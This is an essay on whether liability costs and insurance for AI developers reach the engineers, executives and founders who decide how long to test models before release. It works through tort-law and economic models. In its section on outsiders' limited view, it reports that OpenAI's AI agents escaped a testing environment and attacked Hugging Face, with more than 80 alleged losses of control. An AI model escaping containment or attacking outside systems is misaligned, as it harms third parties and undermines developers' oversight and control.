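# Whether liability costs reach the individuals who decide AI safety effort

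## Liability, insurance and the people who decide on safety

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. The payment can be damages that a court awards, a settlement that ends a lawsuit, or a civil penalty that goes to the state. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system hurts someone, the duty may fall on the company that developed it, a business that deployed it, or the user who gave it the task, and American courts have yet to settle when the developer has to pay. Liability is meant both to compensate victims and to prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. Companies also buy liability insurance, under which an insurer pays part of these costs in return for a regular premium. Individuals inside a company decide how long to test a model, under pressure from other people to test more or less, and it is far from clear how much the company's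 liability costs affect any of them.

Suppose a developer has a new model nearly ready for release. The team that tests it for dangerous behaviour has found odd results. Nobody knows yet whether they mean anything, and the team wants four more weeks of testing. A rival is about to launch a model of similar strength, and customers who sign with the rival in those four weeks may not come back. Somebody has to choose between shipping now, waiting, and shipping a restricted version while the tests go on.

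The example is invented, but AI developers do face this choice. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to list its shares on the stock market in October 2026. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) that the company told investors it may delay, restrict or abandon a release when its evaluations show that more testing is needed. Anthropic also warned in the filing that doing so could hurt its competitive position and customer relations.

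### Who has a hand in the decision

Engineers and researchers run the tests and build the safeguards. They rarely choose the launch date, but they control how thoroughly they look for problems and what goes into the write-up. Team leads divide staff time and computing power within a budget, and decide whether to report unusual results to their superiors and request a delay. Executives set the budget and the launch date. Directors, who sit on the company's board, can dismiss the chief executive and ask to see the test results, though most of what they know comes from the executives they oversee. Investors supply the money, and some vote for directors. Founders are often both executives and directors.

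Who makes the final decisions depends on the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusually complex arrangement. Seven co-founders, through a company of their own, will hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. Employees other than the founders get shares that carry votes on only a few matters. Investors who buy the listed shares get one vote per share, while the company's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For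 AI IPOs*, Law360 highlighted the filing's warning that shareholders with votes may find it difficult to replace directors and managers.

The founders' special share, the trust's shares and the employees' voting shares carry no claim on the company's money, so power over the decision is separate from a financial interest in the outcome. If a lawsuit cuts Anthropic's value by a tenth, the trustees lose nothing, and founders and staff lose only through any ordinary shares they also own. The engineer who best understands the odd results may have no say over the release date, and an investor with billions at stake may never hear about those results.

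### Safety effort, and why outsiders see so little of it

Safety effort means the time, money, computing power and delay that go into making an AI system less likely to cause harm. It includes the four weeks and the use of chips to run tests when they could be training the next model. Deterrence is the effect of an expected legal cost on what people do before any harm occurs. It differs from compensation because a company can pay every victim in full and still have tested no more than it would have without the law.

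Two well-known problems weaken deterrence even if one treats the company as a single decision-maker. The first is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. A developer whose insurer pays for accidents might settle for two weeks of testing instead of four. The second is that a company can be judgment-proof, which means that it owes more than all its assets, so liability beyond those assets has no deterrent effect. A developer worth $100 billion that causes $500 billion of harm can pay at most a fifth of it, and would lose no more money if the harm were $5 trillion.

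Outsiders can observe very little safety effort directly. Most of it happens inside the company before release, and a customer can't tell from the finished model whether it was tested for eight weeks or four. Outsiders can also infer almost nothing about safety effort from the outcome of a single launch. If the extra four weeks would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, a developer that skips them would still get through 98 launches in 100 without a serious accident, compared with 99 for a developer that waits.

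Sometimes the company also knows little about what its systems are doing. In July 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a testing environment at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face got in touch, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has since admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had told the public about 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has yet tested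 these allegations. Still, it took a state with subpoena power to get the larger number, and even then the attorney general says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

### What developers may have to pay

Most claims over physical injury or property damage rest on negligence, which requires the injured person to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability is harsher, because the company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argued that American law already exposes developers to negligence claims. One of their hypothetical examples, in which a computer worm written by a model escapes a test environment, came close to what happened at OpenAI two years later. They thought courts could conceivably apply strict liability by classing frontier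 AI development as abnormally dangerous, like storing explosives in a populated area, but would hesitate to do so. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubted that courts would take this step, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

Under negligence, the four weeks help the developer by making harm less likely and, if harm happens anyway, by making a court less likely to find fault. But a good deal of harm never results in a liability payment. As van der Merwe and colleagues pointed out, if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. A final judgment can also take years or even decades, and by then the people in the release meeting may work somewhere else.

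Companies' liability costs so far have been large by ordinary standards. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) lists a $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic reached with copyright holders in 2025, and a Florida jury's award of more than $240 million against Tesla over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software. The copyright case concerned how Anthropic got its training data, so it is weak evidence of what careless testing would cost a company, but it is a useful guide to scale. The settlement equals about 1% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic now has on hand, although Anthropic was much smaller when it settled.

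By August 2026, Axios had counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths, mental distress and other harms that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. By mid-November, at least eight states were also suing the company, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). One of them, Florida, has also sued the chief executive by name, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. On November 12, a group of nonprofits asked a court to block model development at five companies, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). In the European Union, a product-liability directive due in December 2026 will make it easier for people to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software.

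California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, filed on November 16, is the one closest to the release decision because it concerns how a developer tests its models. The California Attorney General blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety. That accusation is about people's choices, but the named defendants are two organisations, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, along with a hundred placeholders for parties the state may identify later. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack.

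The state is seeking court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counts each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two organisations would together owe $400,000. If it counts one violation for each of a million users whom OpenAI misled about safety, they would owe $5 billion. Unlike the penalties, a court order requiring better containment would change safety effort directly, without anyone having to weigh up a cost.

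States have also begun to write fines for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their common core as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even if no harm occurs, a developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a statement that the law forbids, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and her office announced a dedicated AI unit in November, as EconoTimes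 reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026).

New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.00008% of OpenAI's reported $1.25 trillion valuation. The same proportion of a $500,000 household's wealth would be 40 cents. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gave that valuation in early November, and the funding round was still open on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI had sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September but lowered its target when investors showed less interest than it expected. The reduction was 150,000 times the maximum first fine.

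Legislators could have set higher fines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which never became law, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, a first violation could have cost $100 million. The small fines legislators chose may still matter, because courts often treat the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence. A $1 million penalty against a company for ignoring its own framework could help an injured person win a much larger sum in a separate case.

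### The argument

EconoFact treats the role insurers end up playing as one of the crucial factors in who develops AI systems and how. The worry about moral hazard also implies that insurance affects developers' behavior, since a developer would have little reason to wait four weeks before a release if an insurer pays for the harm. A rival argument holds that this worry is mostly misplaced because so little of the company's liability reaches the people in the release meeting.

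1. A company acts only through people.
2. Liability changes safety effort only by changing what those people expect for themselves, in money, position or standing.
3. In AI developers, little of the cost reaches them.
4. Insurance removes only part of the company's cost.
5. So whether the liability is insured matters little beside the other losses, meaning everything else that weakens the cost on its way from the company's accounts to a person's decision.

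The sections that follow test these premises in turn, against economic models, the record of other industries and what is known of AI developers.

Premise 1 is close to a truism. Premise 2 is a stronger claim than it seems. It is consistent with an engineer holding out for the four weeks because she doesn't want strangers to get hurt, since her reason has nothing to do with liability. It is harder to reconcile with a company lawyer who insists on the delay because the lawyer's job is to keep the company out of court. The lawyer is responding to liability, and it isn't clear that personal gain or loss is involved. Premises 3 and 4 are factual claims, and whether they are true could differ between a founder with a large shareholding and an engineer who joined last spring.

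The step to the conclusion also works only if "little" means little in absolute terms, or little compared with some other influence on the decision, because an insurer who pays half of a bill also halves whatever part of it would have reached a given person, however small. And anyone who relies on premise 3 to stop worrying about insurance has to accept that, if the cost barely reaches the people who decide, liability with no insurance at all wouldn't do much to secure the four weeks either.

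## How a cost to the company becomes a reason for a person

A court can fine a company but can't send it to prison. A judge can threaten a penniless person with jail, but can't threaten a company with losing more money than it has. To show how much this weakens the law, Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, imagined a company with $10 million that could gain $1 million by committing a crime. If prosecutors catch such crimes only 8% of the time, the fine has to reach $12.5 million to offset the expected gain, which is more than the company has. This is the judgment-proof problem again, and because detection is so unlikely, it arises over a gain worth just a tenth of the company's wealth.

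Even a fine that the company can afford tends to fall on the wrong people. Shareholders lose money, and lenders' loans become riskier. A company in serious trouble may lay off junior staff who gained nothing from the crime, and one with little competition can pass the fine on to customers by raising prices. Coffee thought this helped explain why judges kept fines low. In the most famous American price-fixing case of the 1950s, which involved electrical equipment, General Electric paid the largest fine of any company, $437,500, which was about 0.1% of its profits.

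Coffee also considered a middle manager's incentives. Suppose breaking a rule carries a 40% risk of a conviction for the company, which would deter most companies. The manager, however, faces a 50% chance of dismissal if the division obeys the rule and misses its profit target. A conviction would hurt the manager only indirectly, so the manager may well break the rule. Coffee described engineers so attached to a project that they suppress bad safety findings, and staff who edit data before passing it up so that their own unit looks good. He admitted that he had exaggerated somewhat. But a launch date is a target too, and the team with the odd test results would have similar reasons to play them down.

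Coffee has remained critical of cash fines. Coffee (2021) remarked that they now seem mainly to raise share prices, and Coffee (2022) proposed non-criminal sanctions on the whole senior management team of a convicted company.

### The company or the employee

The drawback of suing the employee instead is that employees rarely have enough money to pay. Most legal systems therefore use vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for harm that its staff wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. The legal scholars Reinier Kraakman and Alan Sykes examined when this makes sense in separate articles in 1984. Kraakman's *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998) surveyed the work that followed.

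If the company and the employee could both pay in full and bargain easily, it would hardly matter which of them the law held liable, because they would agree in the employment contract who bears the cost. The choice matters when the employee can't pay. Making the company liable then helps if the company can monitor its staff or otherwise influence how careful they are. Sykes warned that if it can't, company liability may even reduce safety, because the employee expects to pay less and nobody else can prevent the accident.

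Company liability also suits AI developers because the company has a decent chance of finding out which of a hundred people caused a failure, while an outsider may have no idea. But Kraakman noted that, in practice, company liability leaves the employee at fault with little to fear beyond losing the job and perhaps some limited savings. It also works badly against senior managers who break the law for their own benefit when the company is close to bankruptcy, since they have little reason to care what the company will owe.

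### What a company can take away from its staff

A liable company has to give its staff a reason to be careful, and it can only take away what they have. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, asked when the company's own penalties are enough. If the company can set pay so that an employee loses as much from an accident as the victims do, the employee takes the right amount of care and the state doesn't need to punish individuals. Their worked example shows how easily this arrangement fails.

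An employee can cut the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by taking care, at a personal cost of $2,000. Care is worthwhile because it prevents $15,000 of harm on average. After an accident, the most the company can do to the employee is withhold their wages, about $32,000. Care lowers the chance of losing those wages by three percentage points, which is worth about $970 to the employee, less than the $2,000 it costs them. So the employee doesn't take care, even though the company will have to pay the full $500,000 if there is an accident.

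If the state also fines the employee $100,000, the employee has about $133,000 at stake. Being careful is then worth $4,000 to the employee, who therefore takes care. The company has to pay higher wages to make up for the risk of a fine, but its total cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell also concluded that a company that pays for all the harm it causes already does everything it can to make its staff careful, so punitive damages would give it no new way to do so.

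Shavell (1997), in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, added that the worst a careless employee usually suffers is dismissal. He gave the example of a nuclear power plant operator who earns $50,000 and could cause hundreds of millions of dollars of injuries. The company might pay $70,000 so that the operator has a better job to lose. The raise is worthwhile if the extra care saves the company more than $20,000 in expected liability. In one range of the model, raising liability has no effect on care, because the company has already cut pay after an accident to zero and the liability isn't yet large enough to justify paying above the market rate.

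In both models, the company can't observe how careful its staff are. That assumption fits an engineer deciding how hard to look for problems. It fits the choice of release date much less well, because a chief executive can order extra testing and see whether it took place. For that decision, the chief executive needs a reason to order the testing.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) considers what a liable company can do besides docking pay. It can make misconduct harder, for example through better controls or by screening the people it hires, and it can investigate its own staff and report them, often more cheaply than the state could. But a company that looks for wrongdoing may produce evidence against itself, as Arlen had pointed out in 1994. An injured person's lawyer would find the odd test results very useful, and a developer that never ran the tests would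 have none to hand over. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favoured high penalties, with a reduction for companies that monitor their staff and report what they find.

In a footnote, they conceded that managers of listed companies bear much of the cost of prevention but do not directly bear the company's liability. They thought that such managers still care enough about profits for companies to behave roughly as the theory predicts. Premise 3 in effect assumes that they are wrong about AI developers.

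### A model of one person's choice

The condition that Polinsky and Shavell used for their employee can be extended to anyone with a hand in a release. A person keeps adding safety effort until a little more would cost them as much as it saves them:

c′(e) = −p′(e) × [s(1 − k)L + R]

The left side is the personal burden of a little more effort, including extra hours, an argument with the boss and, as with Coffee's middle manager, the risk of dismissal for missing a target. On the right, −p′(e) is how much that effort lowers the chance of an accident, and the bracket is what the person would lose if the accident happened. The figures in the table are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

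| Symbol | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Safety effort | One extra month of testing |
| p | Chance of an accident that leads to liability | 2% without the month, 1% with it |
| L | Liability, what the company then owes | $10 billion |
| k | Insured share, the fraction an insurer pays | Zero to begin with |
| s | Equity exposure, the fraction of the company's value that the person owns or is promised | 0.01% |
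| R | Career penalty, what the person loses in position, later earnings and standing | Zero to begin with |

The company owes L, which counts only up to what the company is worth. An insurer pays a share k of it, and the company pays the remaining (1 − k)L. Someone who owns a fraction s of the company therefore loses s(1 − k)L. The career penalty isn't multiplied by s, because the person bears all of it.

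In the running example, the extra month saves the company 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million on average. An employee who owns 0.01% of the company saves $10,000. If the company is worth $100 billion, this employee's shares are worth $10 million, and the saving is a thousandth of that. This is a modest gain to weigh against an argument with the boss about the launch date. An accident would cost the employee $1 million, so someone who dislikes risk would pay more than $10,000 for the extra month.

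### Why a bigger stake does not by itself favour safety

Owning more of the company would not necessarily make staff more careful, because a shareholder bears the same share of the cost of delay as of the liability. The extra month delays the release, and if that costs the company an amount D, a person with a stake of s loses s × D.

If we ignore the career penalty and the trouble of arguing for the extra month, the employee should want to wait when 0.01% of D is less than 0.01% of $100 million, or simply when D is less than $100 million. A founder with 10% of the company has $10 million at stake in the extra month instead of $10,000, but should also want to wait when D is less than $100 million, because the stake s multiplies both sides and cancels. A larger stake therefore makes people care more about the decision without changing which option they prefer.

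Two things can stop the equity share s from cancelling out, and they have opposite effects. One is the personal cost of effort. Suppose arguing for a month's delay costs an employee the equivalent of $20,000, and the delay would leave the company $50 million better off overall. An employee with 0.01% of the company would gain only $5,000 from the delay, so she keeps quiet. An employee with 0.1% would gain $50,000, so she speaks up. In this case more equity favours safety.

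The other is the career penalty. Suppose a manager would lose $5 million in future earnings after a serious accident (another invented figure) and bears no personal cost for requesting the month. The month saves this manager $50,000 on average, in addition to any effect on the value of their shares. With 0.01% of the company, the manager would accept a delay costing the company up to $600 million, but with 1%, the limit drops to $105 million. With the smaller stake, fear for their career makes the manager far more cautious than the company's owners would like, and the larger stake brings the manager's limit closer to the owners'. In general, a bigger stake increases safety effort when the personal cost of a little more effort is greater than the career protection it provides, and reduces it when the career protection is greater.

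The argument that insurance hardly matters can't rest on small shareholdings alone. It needs large career penalties or large personal costs. If an insurer pays half of the liability, the most expensive delay that a pure shareholder would accept falls from $100 million to $50 million, whether the shareholder owns 0.01% or 10%. This is because a smaller stake reduces the shareholder's portion of the liability and of the cost of delay in the same proportion. For the manager with 0.01% and a career to lose, the limit falls only from $600 million to $550 million. Insurance also changes little for an employee who would never risk a row with the boss anyway.

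### When a heavier penalty does less than it should

The same cancelling occurs in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025; working paper, revised May 2026), which models a manager who divides effort between a useful activity and a harmful one in return for a small share of the profits. A fine on the company reaches the manager only through that share, and so do the profits from the harmful activity. If causing harm still pays for the company after the fine, it therefore also pays for the manager.

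The company can then adjust the manager's pay in response to the fine. In the paper's numerical example, the manager starts with 0.40% of profits and the harmful activity does 9 units of damage to society. A moderate fine would reduce the damage to 7.65 if the manager's contract stayed the same. But the fine also makes the manager's work less rewarding, so the company raises the share to 0.42% to restore the manager's effort. Damage then rises to 8.17, which undoes nearly two-fifths of the reduction. This can happen even if the shareholders don't want the harm, as long as they want a manager who works hard for the company's profits.

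A stricter rule can increase harm. Admati and colleagues considered a fixed fine for any company whose harmful activity exceeds a set limit. Lowering the limit at first makes the company cut back to stay under it. But if the limit drops too far, staying under it costs more than the fine, so the company pays the fine and does as much harm as it would with no limit. Fining the manager personally is a stronger deterrent, since the manager bears the whole fine instead of a small part of it. But the company can respond by giving the manager more shares or promising to cover the manager's losses.

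They assumed that the law is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable, and cited an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed American companies are ever discovered. In the running example, this corresponds to a delay that costs more than $100 million. The company then gains by skipping the month of testing, and so does anyone whose only interest is their shares. They also assumed that contracts can't reward misconduct directly, because a court wouldn't enforce a promise to pay for something illegal. That assumption fits AI developers poorly, because skipping a month of optional testing is usually legal. A developer is therefore free to pay a bonus for launching on time, or for finding dangerous behaviour before the launch.

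If moderate fines do too little, lawmakers might threaten the company's survival instead. Hamdani and Klement (2008) argued in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* that this can backfire, although people commonly assume that such a threat makes firms very careful. Their main example was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, which a jury convicted in 2002 over the destruction of documents about its client Enron. The conviction put the firm out of business, and 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. A firm can be put out of business only once. If any single case of misconduct would do that, and the firm can reduce misconduct but not eliminate it, preventing one case may not be worth the expense because another could still destroy the firm.

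If a company has ten projects, each with an independent 30% chance of an accident that destroys the company, it has a 2.8% chance of surviving. Making one project perfectly safe raises that to 4.0%, a gain of 1.2 percentage points. If that project were the only danger, the same work would gain 30 points. A separate fine for each accident avoids this problem as long as the company can afford them all, because preventing an accident always saves one fine. Hamdani and Klement found a similar effect among partners who jointly own a professional firm. A partner who expects a colleague to ruin the firm will lose the same stake either way, and so has less reason to avoid misconduct. An engineer with shares in a large developer could reason in the same way.

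The effect is weak when ruin is unlikely. If a developer's other projects together carry a 5% chance of ruining it, removing one more ruinous risk is worth only 5% less than if those projects carried no such risk. So the effect matters mainly for companies that already expect something else to ruin them.

### Reasons other than personal gain

The reasoning so far assumes that people add up expected gains and losses, but there is good evidence that they often don't. Cox (1997), in *Private Litigation and the Deterrence of Corporate Misconduct*, describes a manager who can reach a sales target, and earn a $50,000 bonus, only by fixing prices with competitors. There is a 10% chance that the authorities find out, which would cost her a $50,000 fine and $1.15 million in future earnings, so R accounts for nearly all of her loss. If she obeys the law and misses the target, she has a 50% chance of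 losing her job and $150,000 in earnings. Each choice costs her $75,000 on average, but colluding is much riskier, so someone who weighed the two carefully would obey the law.

But she may already think of the bonus as hers. Obeying the law then means a certain loss, which she can avoid only by colluding. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people facing a certain loss tend to gamble and to ignore unlikely events. So the manager colludes, and a bigger fine may not change her mind. A team that has promised a launch date could easily see missing it as a loss, as she would see losing the bonus. The team could also treat both 2% and 1% as zero, in which case the size of L would hardly matter to it, with or without insurance. Cox concluded that catching more offenders achieves much more than punishing them harder.

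In *Battle for Our Souls*, Arlen and Kornhauser (2023) more directly challenge premise 2, that liability works only through what people expect for themselves. Drawing on psychology, they argued that people want to think of themselves as ethical and want others to think so too, so a law can influence them by declaring something wrong, apart from any penalty. If they are right, an engineer may refuse to sign off on a test because she would be ashamed to break the law, even if she owns no shares and nobody would ever trace the decision to her. The bracket in the model leaves out her shame, because R covers only what other people take from her, such as jobs and standing.

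Arlen and Kornhauser did not think that shame is enough. Most decisions are quick and intuitive, and people are good at finding excuses for what suits them, so self-interest tends to win unless the law is prominent in their minds when they choose. Employers have a lot of control over whether it is. In a shorter account of the work, Arlen and Kornhauser described companies that give staff so many urgent tasks that they have no time to think, or that let high performers get away with breaking the rules. People also feel less guilt when a decision is shared out so that no one person is responsible. Arlen and Kornhauser wanted companies to be liable as well as individuals because a company that profits from misconduct has little reason to arrange its workplace so that staff notice the law.

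Their argument concerns people who break the law knowingly or on purpose. It applies well to a developer that lies about its safety framework, since the people involved would recognise that as clearly wrong. The extra month of testing fits the argument less well because no law sets how long the team must test. People can disagree in good faith about whether four weeks is careful or excessive, so anyone involved has less to feel ashamed of.

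Arlen and Kornhauser expected companies to rearrange the workplace once liability has removed the profit from misconduct, but executives would have to do it. They need a reason of their own to respond to the company's losses, such as their shares, their jobs or a sense of duty to the company. Premise 2 is therefore too strong as a claim about everyone in the release meeting, but more plausible for the executives who set the deadlines. That makes premise 3 harder to defend, because liability could mean almost nothing to most of the staff and still change how they all work, if enough of it reaches the few people who decide how much time everyone else gets for testing.

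## What liability insurance takes off the company's bill

A lawsuit affects an executive who owns shares only through the costs that insurers don't cover, and for most American defendants those costs are very small. In 1990 insurers made about 93.5% of the country's tort payments (payments for civil wrongs such as negligence), according to figures in Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*. Premise 4 says that insurance removes only part of the company's cost. If insurers paid the same share of an AI developer's liabilities, the premise would still be true, but the company would be left with only about 6.5% of them.

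### Insurance dilution

Insurance dilution is the weakening of a company's incentive to take care when an insurer pays part of its liability. In the running example, an extra month of testing cuts the chance of a $10 billion liability from 2% to 1%, which saves an uninsured company $100 million on average. Suppose an insurer pays half of the liability and charges the same premium whether or not the company tests for the extra month. The extra month then saves the company only $50 million on average, so the dilution is $50 million.

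The model of one person's choice, which multiplies L by (1 − k), is correct only if the premium doesn't depend on safety effort. If the insurer checks the testing and charges what it expects to pay out, the premium is $100 million without the extra month and $50 million with it. The company then saves $50 million on the premium and $50 million on its own half of the liability, so its incentive is $100 million, the same as without insurance. If the company gets back a fraction m of the insurer's saving as a lower premium, insurance removes a share k(1 − m) of the incentive.

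A company that self-insures, meaning it sets aside its own money for claims, still bears the whole loss. So does a company that sets up a captive, an insurance company it owns, unless the captive buys cover from outside insurers. A judgment-proof company avoids part of the loss, but nobody pays the part that exceeds its assets.

| Situation | Who bears the $10 billion | What the extra month saves the company |
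|---|---|---|
| No insurance | The company | $100 million |
| Outside insurer pays half, premium ignores testing | Half the insurer, half the company | $50 million |
| Outside insurer pays half, premium reflects testing | Half the insurer, half the company | $100 million |
| Captive pays half | The company, partly through its captive | $100 million |
| No insurance, company worth only $5 billion | Half the company, half the victims | $50 million |

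A judgment-proof company in this example has the same weak incentive as one with an inattentive insurer. But an insurer with $5 billion at stake, unlike the future victims, can demand to know about the testing before it signs a contract.

Judgment-proof people are the most likely to leave victims unpaid, and they also have the least reason to buy insurance. Shavell gave the example of someone with $20,000 who faces a 10% chance of owing $100,000. Full cover costs $10,000, and four-fifths of that goes toward liability the buyer could not have paid anyway.

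### When cover weakens care

*On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell 1982) examines how insurance affects care when the insurer can see how careful the buyer is, and when it can't. Shavell's later article illustrates both cases with a precaution that costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. The precaution is worth taking because it saves $3,000 on average. If the insurer can see whether the buyer has taken it, full cover costs $10,000 without the precaution and $7,000 with it, so the buyer takes it, just as an uninsured person would.

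If the insurer can't see whether a buyer takes the precaution, a buyer with full cover has no reason to take it, and the insurer, expecting this, charges $10,000. But the insurer can sell a policy that pays only $60,000. This leaves the buyer to pay $40,000 if the loss occurs, so the precaution saves them $1,200 on average and they take it. The insurer doesn't need to check, and charges only $4,200. In Shavell's example, a buyer who dislikes risk prefers this policy to full cover. With cover above about $66,700, a buyer who looked only at average costs would skip the precaution.

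The same arithmetic applies to a developer. Suppose the extra month of testing would cost it $60 million in lost business. With no insurance, it should wait, since the month reduces its expected liability by $100 million. If it has insurance with a premium that doesn't depend on testing, it should wait only if the policy covers no more than $4 billion of the $10 billion liability, leaving the developer to pay at least $6 billion.

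Partial cover does not always keep the buyer careful, because the insurer may have to leave them with more risk than they are willing to bear. Shavell found that when people can choose how much care to take, and not just whether to take a precaution, insured people generally take some care but less than would be best.

Shavell noted that an insurer can also investigate after an accident and refuse to pay if the buyer broke a condition about care. An AI developer's insurer therefore wouldn't have to watch the tests as they happen. The developer's records would probably show whether testing lasted eight weeks or four, but they would show much less about how hard the engineers had looked for problems.

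Shavell thought governments should generally not intervene in liability insurance if injurers pay for all the harm they do. The case for intervening is stronger when injurers are judgment-proof (unable to pay for all the harm they cause) or often escape being sued. A ban on liability insurance may make people more careful when insurers can't observe how careful they are, because without insurance they risk losing everything they own. If insurers can observe this, requiring full cover can make judgment-proof companies more careful, because the premium reflects harm they would otherwise ignore.

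### How much risk stays with the company

Most policies have a deductible, which the company pays first, and a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. With a deductible of d and a limit of M, the insured share of any liability larger than d is

k = min(M, L − d) / L

Under a policy with a $10 million deductible and a $300 million limit, the insurer pays 90% of a $100 million liability, 30% of a $1 billion liability and 3% of a $10 billion liability. It can therefore remove most of the company's incentive to avoid ordinary lawsuits but almost none of its incentive to avoid a disaster.

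Several lawsuits may share a single coverage limit. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) gave the example of a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits against a company with a limit of $5 million per claim. The insurer pays at most $5 million in total because all the lawsuits arise from one breach. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and provides AI cover.

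Insurers also refuse to cover some kinds of harm. Trout thought it almost certain that developers' existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Shavell expected insurers to exclude a company's deliberate decision to disobey a safety regulation, because the company can avoid making that decision and covering it would cost more than obeying. American law may also bar insurers from covering punitive damages and many intentional acts. If that bar applies and a jury awards $100 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, the insurer pays at most $100 million of the $300 million total.

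Because of the exclusion for deliberate wrongdoing, a company may have no cover for the resulting harm if its executives knowingly break a safety rule when deciding on a release. Skipping four weeks of optional testing is also deliberate, but it is usually legal, so an insurer would find it harder to refuse the claim. Trout pointed out that courts tend to side with the policyholder when a policy's wording is ambiguous.

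Finally, an insurer can raise a company's premium after a claim, which is called experience rating. If the insurer pays out $300 million and then adds $30 million a year to the premium for five years, the company has in effect repaid half of the payout. Shavell noted that the prospect of such increases gives even a fully insured buyer some reason to be careful.

### The cover developers have

Ordinary business policies probably cover many of the smaller claims against developers. According to Trout, insurance brokers generally expected these policies to cover most of the harms AI had caused by late 2025, such as false answers and copyright violations.

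Large claims may exceed a company's insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. According to Dey's summary of the report for Reuters, one of the newspaper's sources put the figure significantly lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI could lose in the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against it. The head of cyber risk at Aon, the insurance broker that helped OpenAI buy the cover, said that insurers lacked the capacity to cover companies that provide AI models. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) compared the $300 million with the $60 billion that OpenAI had raised from investors, of which it was 0.5%.

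OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money and had discussed a captive insurer. Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through captives (Trout, 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). Captives are also spreading quickly among AI data centres (Naik, 2026, *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*), but those cover physical risks, not lawsuits.

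The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was paying part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. In May 2026, EconoFact still found the amount unclear. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's October filing confirmed insurance had not paid the full settlement. The insured share, k, was therefore less than one for the largest known payment by an AI developer, but it could have been 10% or 90%.

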